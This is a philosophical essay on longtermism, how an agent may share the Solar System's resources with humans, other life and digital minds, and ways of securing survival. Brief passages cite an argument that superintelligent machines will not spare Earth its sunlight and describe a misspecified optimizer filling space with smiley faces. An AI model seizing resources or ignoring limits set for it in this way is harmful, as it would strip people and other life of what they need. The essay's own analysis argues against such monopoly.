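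The argument gives much less guidance on how large a share people must give away. If risk will soon fall to 0.01%, removing a hundredth of a 20% risk this century is worth 20*v*. An agent that only added up value would accept ruining everyone's life this century to achieve this. Greaves and MacAskill don't accept that conclusion. They allow that there may be an absolute limit on the sacrifice morality can require, and argue that rich societies are far below it. They also say that serious rights violations remain wrong even when they would benefit the distant future.

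Thorstad's model makes longtermism less demanding without any such limit. If the risk is the same in every century, removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth only 0.01*v*, so people could reasonably give up about 1% of this century's well-being for it, but not much more.

Some philosophers object to adding up small benefits across huge numbers of people. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending a billion dollars on AI safety would lower each living person's risk of death by one in 100,000, if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The same money spent on bed nets would save about 250,000 people, many of them small children who face a far greater risk of dying from malaria. Someone who gives priority to the strongest individual claim will buy the nets, however many people might live later. Karri Heikkinen argues that this conflict is so deep that supporters of strong longtermism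 would do better to argue against such views than to try to accommodate them.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that these views rule out too many duties. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War probably made almost no difference to any other particular person, yet many people think there was a duty to fight. But Greaves and MacAskill concede that the soldier was not leaving identified people to die in order to enlist, whereas a donor who stops funding nets may be doing something close to that.

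*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) reprints the case for strong longtermism and includes a chapter by Charlotte Unruh arguing against a moral duty to make the future go best. In another chapter, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that most efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would pass the cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if governments counted only people alive now. This could be true on the figures above, where lowering eight billion people's risk of death by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each.

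### Survival compared with the quality of the future

Someone who wants to help future people can try to ensure that they exist or to improve their lives if they do. MacAskill now thinks the second aim, which he calls Flourishing, deserves roughly as much effort as the first, which he calls Surviving. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, and a surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly reach. The future is then worth 8% of the best on average. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Even raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

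These figures measure the potential gains but not how hard they would be to achieve. A country can stockpile masks on its own, but it can't decide alone how humanity should govern space. MacAskill considers this sort of difficulty the strongest argument against his view and doesn't claim that Flourishing should come first.

The model comes from a supplement, *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025). The full text, which MacAskill posted again in April 2026 as *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), adds that a world close to destruction is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future only 1% as good as the best. If an agent learns that it has just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that it lives in the badly run world rises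 from 50% to 95%. The expected quality of the future it has saved falls from 10% to 1.9% of the best.

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes humanity's chance of surviving later centuries. If that chance is small, Surviving and Flourishing lose value by the same proportion, so their relative value stays the same but both become less important compared with fighting malaria. The assumption may also undervalue Flourishing. MacAskill wants humanity to reach a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low and people make major decisions thoughtfully, and a society like that might bring about the lasting fall in risk that Thorstad doubts.

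The 10% figure also depends on what one values. On MacAskill's scale, a future could be wonderful by our standards and still miss nearly all of what was possible, perhaps because people used most of the stars poorly. Someone who cherishes humanity, as Frick does, would probably not regard a happy civilization that lasted a billion years as a 90% failure. By contrast, someone who is neutral about adding happy lives has reason to sympathize with MacAskill, since on that view improving later lives matters even if creating them does not. MacAskill accepts that our special obligations to people alive now generally favour Surviving, because most near-term catastrophes would harm them too.

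### What an agent may ask of people alive now

Suppose an agent wants people in a rich country to pay an extra tax for protection against extinction, give up a profitable but dangerous technology, and have more children. How much of this it may ask depends on why survival matters.

The interests of the living alone justify the tax if it buys enough safety, just as they justify paying for a fire brigade. According to the *Supplement*, the United States government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay more than a trillion dollars for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Scheffler's argument extends the interests of the living to the next few generations, who will continue their projects. Neither consideration supports spending much now on dangers that will arise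 only in a million years.

The agent can appeal to justice between generations when asking people to save and to stop ruining the soil, assuming somebody will inherit what they leave. But that kind of justice gives people no reason to have children. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, we don't owe the dead a greater sacrifice than they made.

If humanity has final value, the agent can ask for the tax even when the danger would come long after the grandchildren of everyone alive today have died. But Frick doesn't say how strong this reason is, so his argument doesn't determine whether the tax should be 1% or 10%.

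Jonas and Riedener mainly support giving up the dangerous technology. Jonas would not let anyone gamble with humanity's existence for a more comfortable life. Riedener would ask whether the technology's benefits are proportionate to the risk and whether they could be achieved more safely. A company that lost its profits could not complain of an unusual sacrifice, because nobody is entitled to make money by endangering everyone else.

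The total view can require the most sacrifice. If risk will soon fall, almost any tax would be worth paying unless it left people too poor or too angry to keep protecting the future. If risk stays at 20% per century, the view requires much less, and the nets may come first. Either way, a happy child can count as a benefit on this view, but that doesn't entitle an agent to force anyone to have one. The agent could offer parents money or cheaper childcare, but other taxpayers would have to cover the cost.

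## How much an agent may take for itself

People who pay a tax to protect the future keep most of what they had. But an agent able to build across the Solar System, whether to secure survival or for its own purposes, could leave other beings with nothing to live on, even without attacking them. For example, if it put enough solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun, the Earth would freeze.

An agent monopolizes the conditions of existence if it takes or locks up so much energy, matter, room or habitable environment that others cannot live, or can never arise. It can do this while using very little. A man who fences off the only well in a desert monopolizes the water even if he hardly drinks any. A civilization that burned up a star nobody else needed would use far more, but it might deprive no one.

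Philosophers don't appear to have an established theory of the wrong an agent does by taking too much for itself, but property theory, environmental ethics and space ethics each supply part of one. An agent that combined them would first work out who has a claim on the resources it wants. It would then choose a rule for sharing them, check which of its plans it could not reverse, and only then calculate how much to take. Whether a tenth of the asteroids is a greedy share or a modest one depends on who else needs them.

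### Who has a claim

The claims of people alive now are the easiest to recognize, but future people have claims too. *Ashes to Ashes, Moondust to Moondust* (Burkett 2024) describes a community that fells an entire forest and splits the proceeds equally among its members. The split is fair to the members but leaves their descendants without a forest. Finneron-Burns's idea of a standpoint allows an objection on behalf of whoever lives there later, even though those particular people might never have been born if the forest had stood.

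Other species have claims too, at least if Taylor is right about living things or if it matters that animals can suffer. On Earth these two views lead to similar advice about taking sunlight, since animals can't live without plants. They differ about places with only microbes. According to *Against the Empire* (2008), NASA changed its Galileo spacecraft's final course to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa, although nobody knows whether anything lives there.

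It is harder to say what an agent owes to beings that may yet evolve. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) lists colonizing planets where life may arise in future among the moral questions that interstellar travel would raise. Suppose a warm, wet planet would produce intelligent animals in a billion years. If an agent uses up half the planet's metal and the animals still evolve, they can complain about what it took, but if it dismantles the planet, they will never exist to complain. It would be strange if taking everything were less objectionable than taking half, so anyone who wants to condemn dismantling the planet needs a reason besides the animals' own claims, such as the final value of life. The same paper raises the possibility of a duty to spread life to lifeless places, in which case leaving a dead planet alone might be a mistake.

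Taking resources that another intelligent species controls would be an act of aggression, and *Against the Empire* argues that it would be even harder to justify than a similar seizure on Earth today. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) also suggests a selfish reason for restraint. A civilization that cared about civilizations in general might see a rapidly expanding one as a threat to all the others and destroy it first.

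*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist view that humans have obligations to planets and moons themselves and should leave them as untouched as possible. There may be good reasons to leave a lifeless moon alone, such as its beauty and what scientists could learn from it. But such a moon doesn't need its iron, so mining it monopolizes resources only if some living or conscious being needs what the miners take.

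### Four rules for sharing

The English philosopher John Locke thought that people could come to own things in nature by working on them. In Burkett's example, someone who fells a tree in a common forest and makes a birdhouse from it owns the birdhouse. The Lockean proviso adds that the person must leave enough, and as good, for others. This condition is easy to meet with apples, which grow back. But if a resource is finite and there is no foreseeable last generation, then on a strict reading no one may take any of it, because every tonne taken leaves less for somebody later.

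On a looser reading, people may take more as long as nobody ends up worse off. An essay in the Green European Journal describes travellers to a new planet who agree on rules for mining it without knowing which generation they will belong to, much like the people in Rawls's argument for just savings. They let the pioneers take more than a proportional share of the metal, provided the pioneers turn it into machines, knowledge and institutions that later people will inherit.

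Equal shares become tiny when the future is long, even if they sound fair. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) cite a U.S. Geological Survey figure of about 82 billion tonnes for the Earth's usable iron reserves. If people spread those reserves evenly over the next billion years and recycled nothing, the whole world could use 82 tonnes a year, roughly the weight of one railway locomotive.

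Another rule guarantees everyone else a sufficient minimum and lets the agent keep the rest. One could also give each unit of a resource to whoever would gain the most from it.

To compare the rules, suppose an agent controls 1,000 units of energy. Each other person needs 20 units for a decent life, and could have collected only 5 if the agent had never come along. The agent gets more well-being from every unit than anyone else would. The table shows how much the agent may keep under each rule.

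| Rule | With 9 others | With 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 25 |
| Sufficient minimum for the others | 820 | 220 |
| Looser proviso (nobody worse off than without the agent) | 955 | 805 |
| Whoever gains most | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strict proviso has the same result as equal shares here, since it requires that everyone be able to take as much as the agent does.

The looser proviso is a poor test of monopolizing. It lets the agent leave people with a quarter of what they need, because they would have been just as badly off without the agent. The sufficient minimum is closer to what matters, which is whether others can live. But with 50 others, meeting that minimum uses up the whole supply, and an agent could meet it while giving up little by making sure that few others ever exist. The rule therefore also needs a condition that the agent may not prevent others from arising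 just to keep more for itself. People who are neutral about adding happy lives may accept this condition only where the agent interferes with somebody's freedom to have children.

### Minds that would gain more than humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the hardest case for the rule that favours whoever gains most: a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Robert Nozick had imagined such a creature, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think computers could produce real ones, assuming that suitably built machines can be conscious.

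A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Its pleasures might never fade through boredom, and they might be as intense as the worst human pain. It might also use little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to them would sustain 120 times as much life.

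On a simple utilitarian view, once such minds exist, humans should give them everything and, if no longer useful, die out. Most people will see this as a reason to reject the view, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that more familiar rules also have problems. If a government paid every resident the same basic income, digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind might manage well on it. If each mind also had a vote, the copies would control the government.

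*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes the original paper for conflating two ways of outweighing humans. One mind might gain more from a resource than any person would, or many minds might gain more in total. The difference matters when choosing a rule. Equal shares limit a single ecstatic mind to one share, but a population that copies itself can overwhelm both equal shares and the sufficient minimum, even if none of its members is happier than we are.

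Limits on copying would deal with the problem of numbers. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably ration births, or require parents to set aside enough money for each child beforehand. If humans would accept such rules for themselves, applying them to digital minds that can multiply as fast need not be discrimination.

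Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. The total would be so large that humans might still do at least 90% as well, by ordinary human standards, as they would with all of it. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

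The compromise is attractive to both sides before anyone creates the new minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that keeping to it afterwards, when one side is far stronger, would be harder than agreeing to it. The compromise also doesn't explain why humans should get 0.01% rather than a tenth of that, which a utilitarian would slightly prefer. Neutrality about adding happy lives gives people no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it doesn't settle what to share with them once they exist.

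### What the agent could not undo

Some uses of resources are easier to reverse than others. An agent that collects too much sunlight today can move its collectors and leave tomorrow's sunlight for others, but this won't bring back any species that died out for lack of light. People can recover most metal from old machines, but not the material that rockets expel as propellant. Elvis and Milligan add that people living in space will object to having their homes recycled, since the homes hold the air they breathe.

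The travellers in the Green European Journal adopt the precautionary principle, under which people should act against a threat of irreversible damage even when the science is uncertain. Waiting can also cause irreversible loss, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and the limited number of galaxies a spacecraft could reach, even at nearly the speed of light, falls over time. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) considers another possible limit, that other civilizations have already filled some of those galaxies with their technology.

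An agent that holds back may therefore lose some of the resources it was saving. But by a rough calculation, a delay of a thousand years would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range. The delay would probably be worthwhile if the agent used it to find out who else needed the resources.

### Planetary parks and the one-eighth limit

Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed planetary parks on Mars, modeled on national parks. According to Elvis and Milligan, the parks' rules would forbid leaving waste or spacecraft parts in a park or landing an uncrewed craft there. Visitors would travel on foot or along fixed routes, land only in fixed places, and sterilize the outside of their suits and vehicles. Elvis and Milligan question the ban on uncrewed landings, since a crewed craft would surely pollute more.

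Parks could protect places like Olympus Mons, the largest volcano on Mars, but they don't limit how much people use everywhere else. Elvis and Milligan therefore propose that, while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. People could visit and study the wilderness but not mine it. All generations would share the same eighth.

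The one-eighth fraction comes from exponential growth. If the use of materials grows by 3.5% a year, roughly the rate for iron since the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years, and three doublings take it from an eighth of the total to all of it. A civilization that reached one eighth would therefore have only 60 years to stop growing, or about 22 if its use grew by 10% a year. People tend to notice such growth late. Elvis and Milligan mention the 24 rabbits that settlers released in Australia in 1859, which became 22 million within six years. Three doublings earlier, there were an eighth as many, and they did not yet look like a disaster.

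The limit would still leave people a great deal. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves, and Elvis and Milligan estimate that annual growth of 3.5% would take about 400 years to reach it. This assumes that industry in space starts by using about as much iron as people use on Earth now. If it starts with a thousandth of that, reaching the limit would take another 200 years. By their figures, the icy bodies beyond Neptune would add only about 60 years of growth, and the distant comets of the Oort cloud another 80.

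Elvis and Milligan would let the fraction left untouched vary from object to object. Miners could take more than an eighth of one group of asteroids if others took less elsewhere, and metal from a special object such as Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double toward the limit. This flexibility makes the limit easier to accept but, as they admit, also encourages the kind of cheating that has troubled carbon trading.

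The limit has gaps as a rule against monopolizing. It covers solid bodies better than energy, and it excludes the matter in the Sun. *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so an agent could respect the limit and still control most of what there is to share. The limit also doesn't allocate the usable eighth, so one company might take all of it. Elvis and Milligan want to prevent a sudden shortage, and to justify that they need to assume only a duty to people in the next 500 years or so. They would consider dropping the limit if growth stopped safely, and the wilderness would then need some other protection.

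### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what people should do if technology allowed them to rebuild everything within reach. They suggest preserving the Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other Earth life, and turning the rest into whatever has the most moral value, which they call radical optimization. This might mean making a planet into a giant, happy mind.

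The main argument for this division is that each side would give up very little. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and there are at least a hundred billion galaxies, so the optimizers would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole Solar System alone. Life on Earth would also lose little, since it has so far done little outside the Solar System except send out five probes. The division might also prevent a war between people who want to transform everything and people who want to keep what exists.

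It would also hedge against failure. If people told a machine to maximize happiness and it filled space with smiley faces, the Earth would still be there. Baum and Owe acknowledge that this works only if the machine respects the boundary.

Someone who wants to maximize value can object that the Earth could be improved too, just as planting a forest might improve a desert. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this objection and say they can't definitively reject it. Whether anyone may replace humans with something better is a separate question from how much space to leave them while they exist.

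Others would leave the entire cosmos to the natural processes that produced stars, planets and life. Baum and Owe reply that turning the Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so making dead planets like the Earth seems clearly good. They are also sceptical of letting Earth life and optimized beings live side by side, because the Earth would then not really be preserved. They leave to later research the objection that ordinary arithmetic cannot rank the binary and its rivals if all of them have some chance of producing infinite value.

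Although these fractions are tiny, the position of the boundary affects how long life inside it could survive. If the boundary ran just outside the Moon's orbit, Earth life would have nowhere to go when the Sun became too bright. A boundary around the Solar System would postpone the problem until the Sun died. A preserve meant to outlast the Sun therefore needs at least a few other stars, which the optimizers could easily spare.

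Under the binary, everything outside the boundary also serves a single idea of what is good. Baum and Owe describe variants that divide space among several such ideas, or that keep preserves, like the holes in Swiss cheese, around other places of special moral importance. The preserves would protect beings who already live there, but to protect beings that may yet evolve, somebody would have to identify the right planets in advance.

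### What space law forbids

The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, better known as the Outer Space Treaty, already rules out one kind of monopoly. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or in any other way. Article I requires that the use of space benefit all countries and gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. The treaty, which came into force in October 1967 according to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, also requires states to have due regard for one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination, and supervise what their companies do in space.

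The Outer Space Treaty restricts ownership more clearly than consumption. It doesn't cap how much a state may use, so a country could exhaust a rare deposit without claiming the ground. It also leaves unclear whether a company owns the metal it mines from an asteroid. The treaty refers to the interests of countries and "all mankind", so a Martian microbe would benefit mainly from the rule against contamination. Any state can withdraw on one year's notice.

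Some people want private property rights in space because the prospect of owning land there would encourage settlement and so help humanity survive. Milligan's *Property Rights and the Duty to Extend Human Life* (2011) argues that the duty to secure survival is important but not overriding, and that the practical needs of settlement may conflict with other duties. If so, a company can't claim an asteroid simply because its plans would make extinction less likely.

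### The cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight

From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc with a radius R of about 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to the Earth, about 150 million kilometres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share of the sunlight is therefore πR²/(4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An agent that wanted the rest of the Sun's light could let the Earth keep this share and still collect almost all of the rest, but the exact amount would depend on where it put the collectors. Collectors orbiting far beyond the Earth would miss only the light that the planet blocks. Collectors halfway to the Sun would have to avoid shading the Earth. If they did so by leaving a permanent gap all around the plane of the Earth's orbit, wide enough to keep the whole Sun visible from the Earth, about half a percent of the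 Sun's light would escape. This is roughly ten million times what the Earth receives, although other collectors farther out could catch most of it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares the Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77.18 of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give away such sums on request. The comparison supports a prediction about what superintelligent machines would do, but a similar point applies to what they should do. Arnault doesn't owe a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it; the stranger needs some claim to the money. Small claims also add up. The Sun's output would cover about 2.2 billion shares as big as the Earth's, and an agent that granted that many claims would have nothing left.

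The comparison leaves out that living things on Earth already depend on this light. Arnault would be giving away his own money, whereas the agent would be taking something that others were using before it arrived. That would be more like taking the last $77 from someone who needs it for food. The looser proviso forbids this because it makes the inhabitants worse off, and the sufficient minimum forbids it because they would die. Once they have a claim, the agent can't say that respecting it would be too demanding, because the agent would give up so little. The rule that favours whoever gains most would instead give even the Earth's sliver of light to super-beneficiaries, because they would do more good with each unit, however few units there are.

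### One controller or many

An agent might defend a monopoly by arguing that one careful owner would keep life going longer than many rivals would. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, supplies part of this defence in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). He expects intelligent life to spread through space like "a horde of locusts" and devour all the matter it can reach. The more species do this, the sooner the resources run out and all of them die.

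Tipler doesn't call for rationing energy. He thinks the speed of light makes it impossible to govern a galaxy, and that a limit on the total matter life may convert into energy would doom life. But a limit on yearly use is different from a limit on total use, and if the supply is finite, using it more slowly makes it last longer. Tipler thinks the supply can be unlimited because he expects the universe to eventually collapse, which would release ever more energy. If it keeps expanding instead, there is a case for restraint.

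A single controller could prevent wasteful races and wars, but there would be nobody left to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of ruining everything it controls. If ten independent groups each have a 20% chance of ruining only their own share, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. But if each group also has a 2% chance of destroying everyone, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, and the single controller is safer. The groups must also be independent, because ten settlements that run on the same faulty software could all fail on the same day.

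The case for a monopoly is therefore strongest where any one group could kill everybody, for example with an engineered virus. Even there, it supports control over the virus, not over resources such as sunlight and iron. Governments that ban private armies still let people keep their farms. Similarly, a controller could police the most dangerous technologies and leave most resources to others.

Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could govern the whole Solar System in the long run. They credit Soviet rule with saving the Belovezhskaya pushcha, an ancient European forest, because the state could override anyone who wanted to cut it down. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and much of the forest is now at risk. Even when a central authority protects something well, the protection may depend on that authority's survival.

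*Against the Empire* allows that the need to survive might justify displacing alien life, but argues that expansion can't be necessary while any other way of surviving remains open. An agent that wants to hold everything for safety's sake should likewise have to show that life could not last if others kept their own shares. It would also need to give others a way to take over if it failed, which is hard when it holds all the energy they would need.

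## Choosing how to secure survival

An agent that claims a large share of the Sun's energy for the sake of survival should be able to say what it needs the energy for. Some ways of protecting life need very little energy. Tracking asteroids takes a few telescopes, and scrapping nuclear weapons mostly takes time. A self-sufficient town on Mars would take far more energy and metal, and might not be ready for centuries. These methods also protect different things, so the choice between them depends on why the agent wants survival.

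### Preventing catastrophes

People can start at once on preventing the dangers they create themselves, such as nuclear war, engineered viruses and global warming, along with some natural ones, mainly asteroids. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, and taking better care of Earth will not keep the Sun from brightening.

Almost every argument for survival supports prevention. Prevention saves living people from an early death, which matters to a contractualist, and it keeps possible the future that matters on the total view or Frick's argument. It also includes averting the self-inflicted disasters that trouble Riedener most. Someone who cares about life as such has a less direct reason to support it. Most disasters that could kill every human would spare plenty of microbes, but those microbes will need a technological species to carry them off Earth before the oceans disappear.

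Someone who expects most of the future's value to lie in space can still put prevention before settlement. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, holds that only experiences have final value and that they count equally wherever they occur. He calculates that if people surrounded a billion stars with solar collectors and stayed until the stars went out, they would have about 10²³ times as much energy as the Earth can offer. He also cites an estimate by Ćirković that each century of delay in settling space would lose 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes.

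Baum usually puts preventing the collapse of civilization ahead of settling space. Nobody can yet estimate what a space civilization would cost, and if it cost 10²³ times as much as reducing poverty, it might not be worthwhile. It would also take so long to build that people today can do little more than prepare for it. Most importantly, settlement can wait for as long as civilization survives, whereas a civilization that collapsed might never regain the ability to leave the Earth. Baum admits that speeding up settlement also has great value, and that showing which matters more could take a lot of work.

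A rough calculation supports him. If settlers could live well across space for a billion years, arriving a century late would lose one ten-millionth of that time. The delay is therefore worth it if a century of work on safety raises the chance of ever getting there by more than one in ten million. If the risk of extinction stays high, as in Thorstad's model, a century is a larger part of the expected future and the case for delay is weaker.

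### Refuges and stored knowledge

A sealed, well-stocked refuge could let a small group outlive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. People could build one within years. It would help most against disasters that are deadly but temporary, such as a pandemic, or the darkness after an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. It would fail if the disaster outlasted the food, or if someone infected entered before it was sealed.

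On the total view, the survival of a few hundred people could matter more than the deaths of billions, as in Parfit's comparison, because the survivors' descendants could repopulate the Earth. A contractualist who counts only the complaints of living people will focus on the fact that eight billion people had to compete for a few hundred places, and will ask who chose the survivors.

Stored knowledge makes a refuge more valuable to someone who cares about humanity as a continuing community. Survivors without records would be a little like Frick's vanishing generations, who know nothing of the people before them. Collections of living material serve other species. *Greening the Universe* (Owe 2022) calls for comprehensive collections of seeds, microorganisms and DNA to stock new worlds. A plant species can be regrown from frozen seeds, but a DNA sample from an elephant is of little use without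 a living animal to carry the calf. Neither the seeds nor the DNA are of any use unless people survive to use them.

### Settlements beyond Earth

A settlement that could survive without the Earth would protect against dangers that strike one planet, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, and eventually against the overheating of the Earth. It would best serve the aim of preserving persons or humanity. Other animals would benefit only if the settlers took them along and the animals' lives there were good.

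In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, Schwartz (2020) argues that there is, in principle, a duty to settle space so that humanity survives in the long run, and that the non-identity problem doesn't defeat this duty. But he thinks settlements will not protect survival effectively for the foreseeable future. He sees no urgent need for them and would prioritize scientific exploration for now.

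Schwartz also warns that settlement could wrongfully exploit the settlers and their descendants, and says it would be impermissible if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. A town of a few hundred people might restrict that freedom, because it would need enough births to replace its dead but no more than its air supply could support, and its council would be tempted to enforce both limits.

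Settling Mars or the Moon faces large practical obstacles. *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle and the Moral Value of Becoming a Multiplanetary Species* (Lo Sapio, 2026) summarizes the case Kelly and Zach Weinersmith make in *A City on Mars*. Mars has a third of Earth's gravity and the Moon a sixth, so settlers would lose bone and muscle, and nobody knows whether a woman could carry a pregnancy to term there. Neither place offers enough protection from radiation. A Martian town would need constant supplies from Earth and would probably feel more like a polar research station than a new nation.

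Even a town that overcame all this would help only against dangers that the two worlds don't share. Suppose that in each century a local disaster has a chance *l* of wiping out any given world, and a shared disaster has a chance *s* of wiping out all of them. If these disasters are independent, the risk of extinction with one inhabited world is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*). With two, local disasters end humanity only if they strike both worlds in the same century, so the risk is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*²).

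| Local risk to each world | Shared risk | Risk of extinction with one world | With two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 5.24% |
| 1% | 9% | 9.91% | 9.01% |

When most of the risk is shared, the second world lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. No number of worlds can bring it below the shared risk, *s*. If *s* is 1% a century, humanity has at most a 37% chance of lasting another ten thousand years.

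Much of the present danger may be of this kind. On Ord's estimates, a settlement that protected humanity only from natural disasters would lower this century's total risk from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Some human-made dangers are local too, since a nuclear war on Earth might not reach Mars. But as Owe points out, a habitat that depends on supplies from Earth is vulnerable to whatever happens there. Settlers who can't make their own spare parts may die a few years after the people on Earth do.

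Settlements could also add to the danger. Lo Sapio reports an argument by Daniel Deudney, who wrote *Dark Skies*, that they would reproduce the Earth's power struggles in space. With the figures in the middle row, the second world stops being an advantage if rivalry between the two raises the shared risk from 5% to more than about 9.5%. Mautner estimates that the asteroids could support six thousand trillion people, but that with so many people, biological waste might exhaust life's resources in half a million years. He prefers smaller populations, which could last until the Sun dies.

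Lo Sapio would allow investment in settlement as a supplement to protecting the Earth but never as a substitute for it. For the present century, his advice is much the same as Baum and Schwartz's. It also responds to the worry that people who expect to settle elsewhere will be careless with the Earth. They might be, but that is a question for psychologists, and the same worry applies to refuges.

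### Owe's ecocentric case for expansion

Owe, an environmental philosopher, thinks settlers should take the living world with them. She is an ecocentrist, which means she gives the highest value to the Earth's ecosphere (the single system that living things form with their surroundings) and to the continuation of its history. She also values individual organisms, but unlike Taylor, who is a biocentrist, she can count the loss of an ecosystem as a further loss beyond the deaths in it.

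She first argues that all life on Earth has an interest in avoiding the risk of depending on one planet. She adds that valuable things matter equally wherever and whenever they exist, and that space has room for far more of them. Finally, she wants life to flourish, not merely persist. Sending microbes to other planets might keep life going, but evolution would have to start again from almost nothing. She would rather make some planets suitable for Earth's life, or build habitats that imitate a whole ecosystem. The habitats would leave existing planets alone and might be able to move out of danger.

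Many environmentalists oppose settling space because people have treated the Earth so badly. Owe replies that it would be unjust to condemn all future life for what a few generations of one species have done. Robert Sparrow's objection, which Lo Sapio describes, is harder for her to answer. Sparrow thinks people who want to remake Mars show hubris and blindness to the beauty already there. Owe would leave billions of planets as they are, but she says Earth's nature takes priority over theirs when the two conflict.

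Owe's argument supports a backup better than it supports her goal of "greening the universe". She reasons that if the ecosphere is supremely valuable, a variety of ecospheres must be even more valuable. Lenman refused to make that inference about white rhinos. A person can cherish the living Earth and want a second site in case the first fails, without thinking that a thousand more Earths would be better. Each new Earth might also contain as much suffering as this one. Owe calls reducing that suffering a challenge, but a world without parasites or predators might no longer be the ecosphere she wants to continue.

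### Sending life to other worlds

Directed panspermia is the deliberate sending of life from one planet to another. Mautner believes people could begin it soon, long before anyone can travel to another star. Solar sails, pushed by light, would carry capsules of microbes to nearby stars or to the clouds where clusters of new stars form. He would include hardy plant spores and dormant microscopic animals to give complex life a start. He thinks a few hundred seeded systems would be enough, leaving hundreds of billions of stars untouched.

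If directed panspermia worked, it would protect life against anything that could happen to the Solar System, because the new organisms would need nothing from us. It would not save humans, other animals or human culture. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, points out that humans are unlikely ever to see the results, so only values independent of human well-being can justify a mission. Mautner has such a value, the process that all cells share. Frick's argument does not support a mission, because sending one would not prevent human extinction.

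Mautner also says that a danger to all life is an infinite risk, which no finite benefit can justify. This conflicts with his own calculation that, by current cosmology, the universe can only ever hold a finite amount of life. The claim would also be useless for choosing between policies, because if the loss were infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be as unacceptable as a one-in-two chance.

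### Harm, suffering and no way back

The capsules might land where life already exists. Mautner notes that a probe would need millions of years to find out whether it does, and asks whether we should accept the certain end of our own family of life to avoid a small chance of interfering with another. He would reduce that chance by choosing young planetary systems, where life has probably not begun. If the microbes did meet native life, he says, the two might merge into a new biology, and life would benefit either way.

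That is too optimistic. The newcomers might wipe out the natives, leaving one kind of life where there had been two. Baum observes that an ecocentrist who adds up consequences could accept this if ecosystems flourished more overall. Taylor, however, would count every native organism as a victim. Native life may also be about to start in young systems. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* asks when in the Earth's past, if ever, it would have become wrong for aliens to colonize this planet, since they would probably have prevented our evolution. Most people are presumably glad that this colonization did not happen.

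O'Brien is more concerned about missions that succeed so well that sentient animals evolve, and argues that such a mission would have negative value. Wild animals on Earth suffer a great deal, and O'Brien traces this to features of natural selection that would operate on any planet. If a fish lays a million eggs in her lifetime and the population stays the same size, about two of her young survive to replace her and her mate, and the other 999,998 die early. How bad this is depends on whether hatchlings feel anything, which is as uncertain for other planets as it is for Earth. But help would be slow to arrive, since animals on Earth existed for more than 500 million years before any of them could think of helping the rest.

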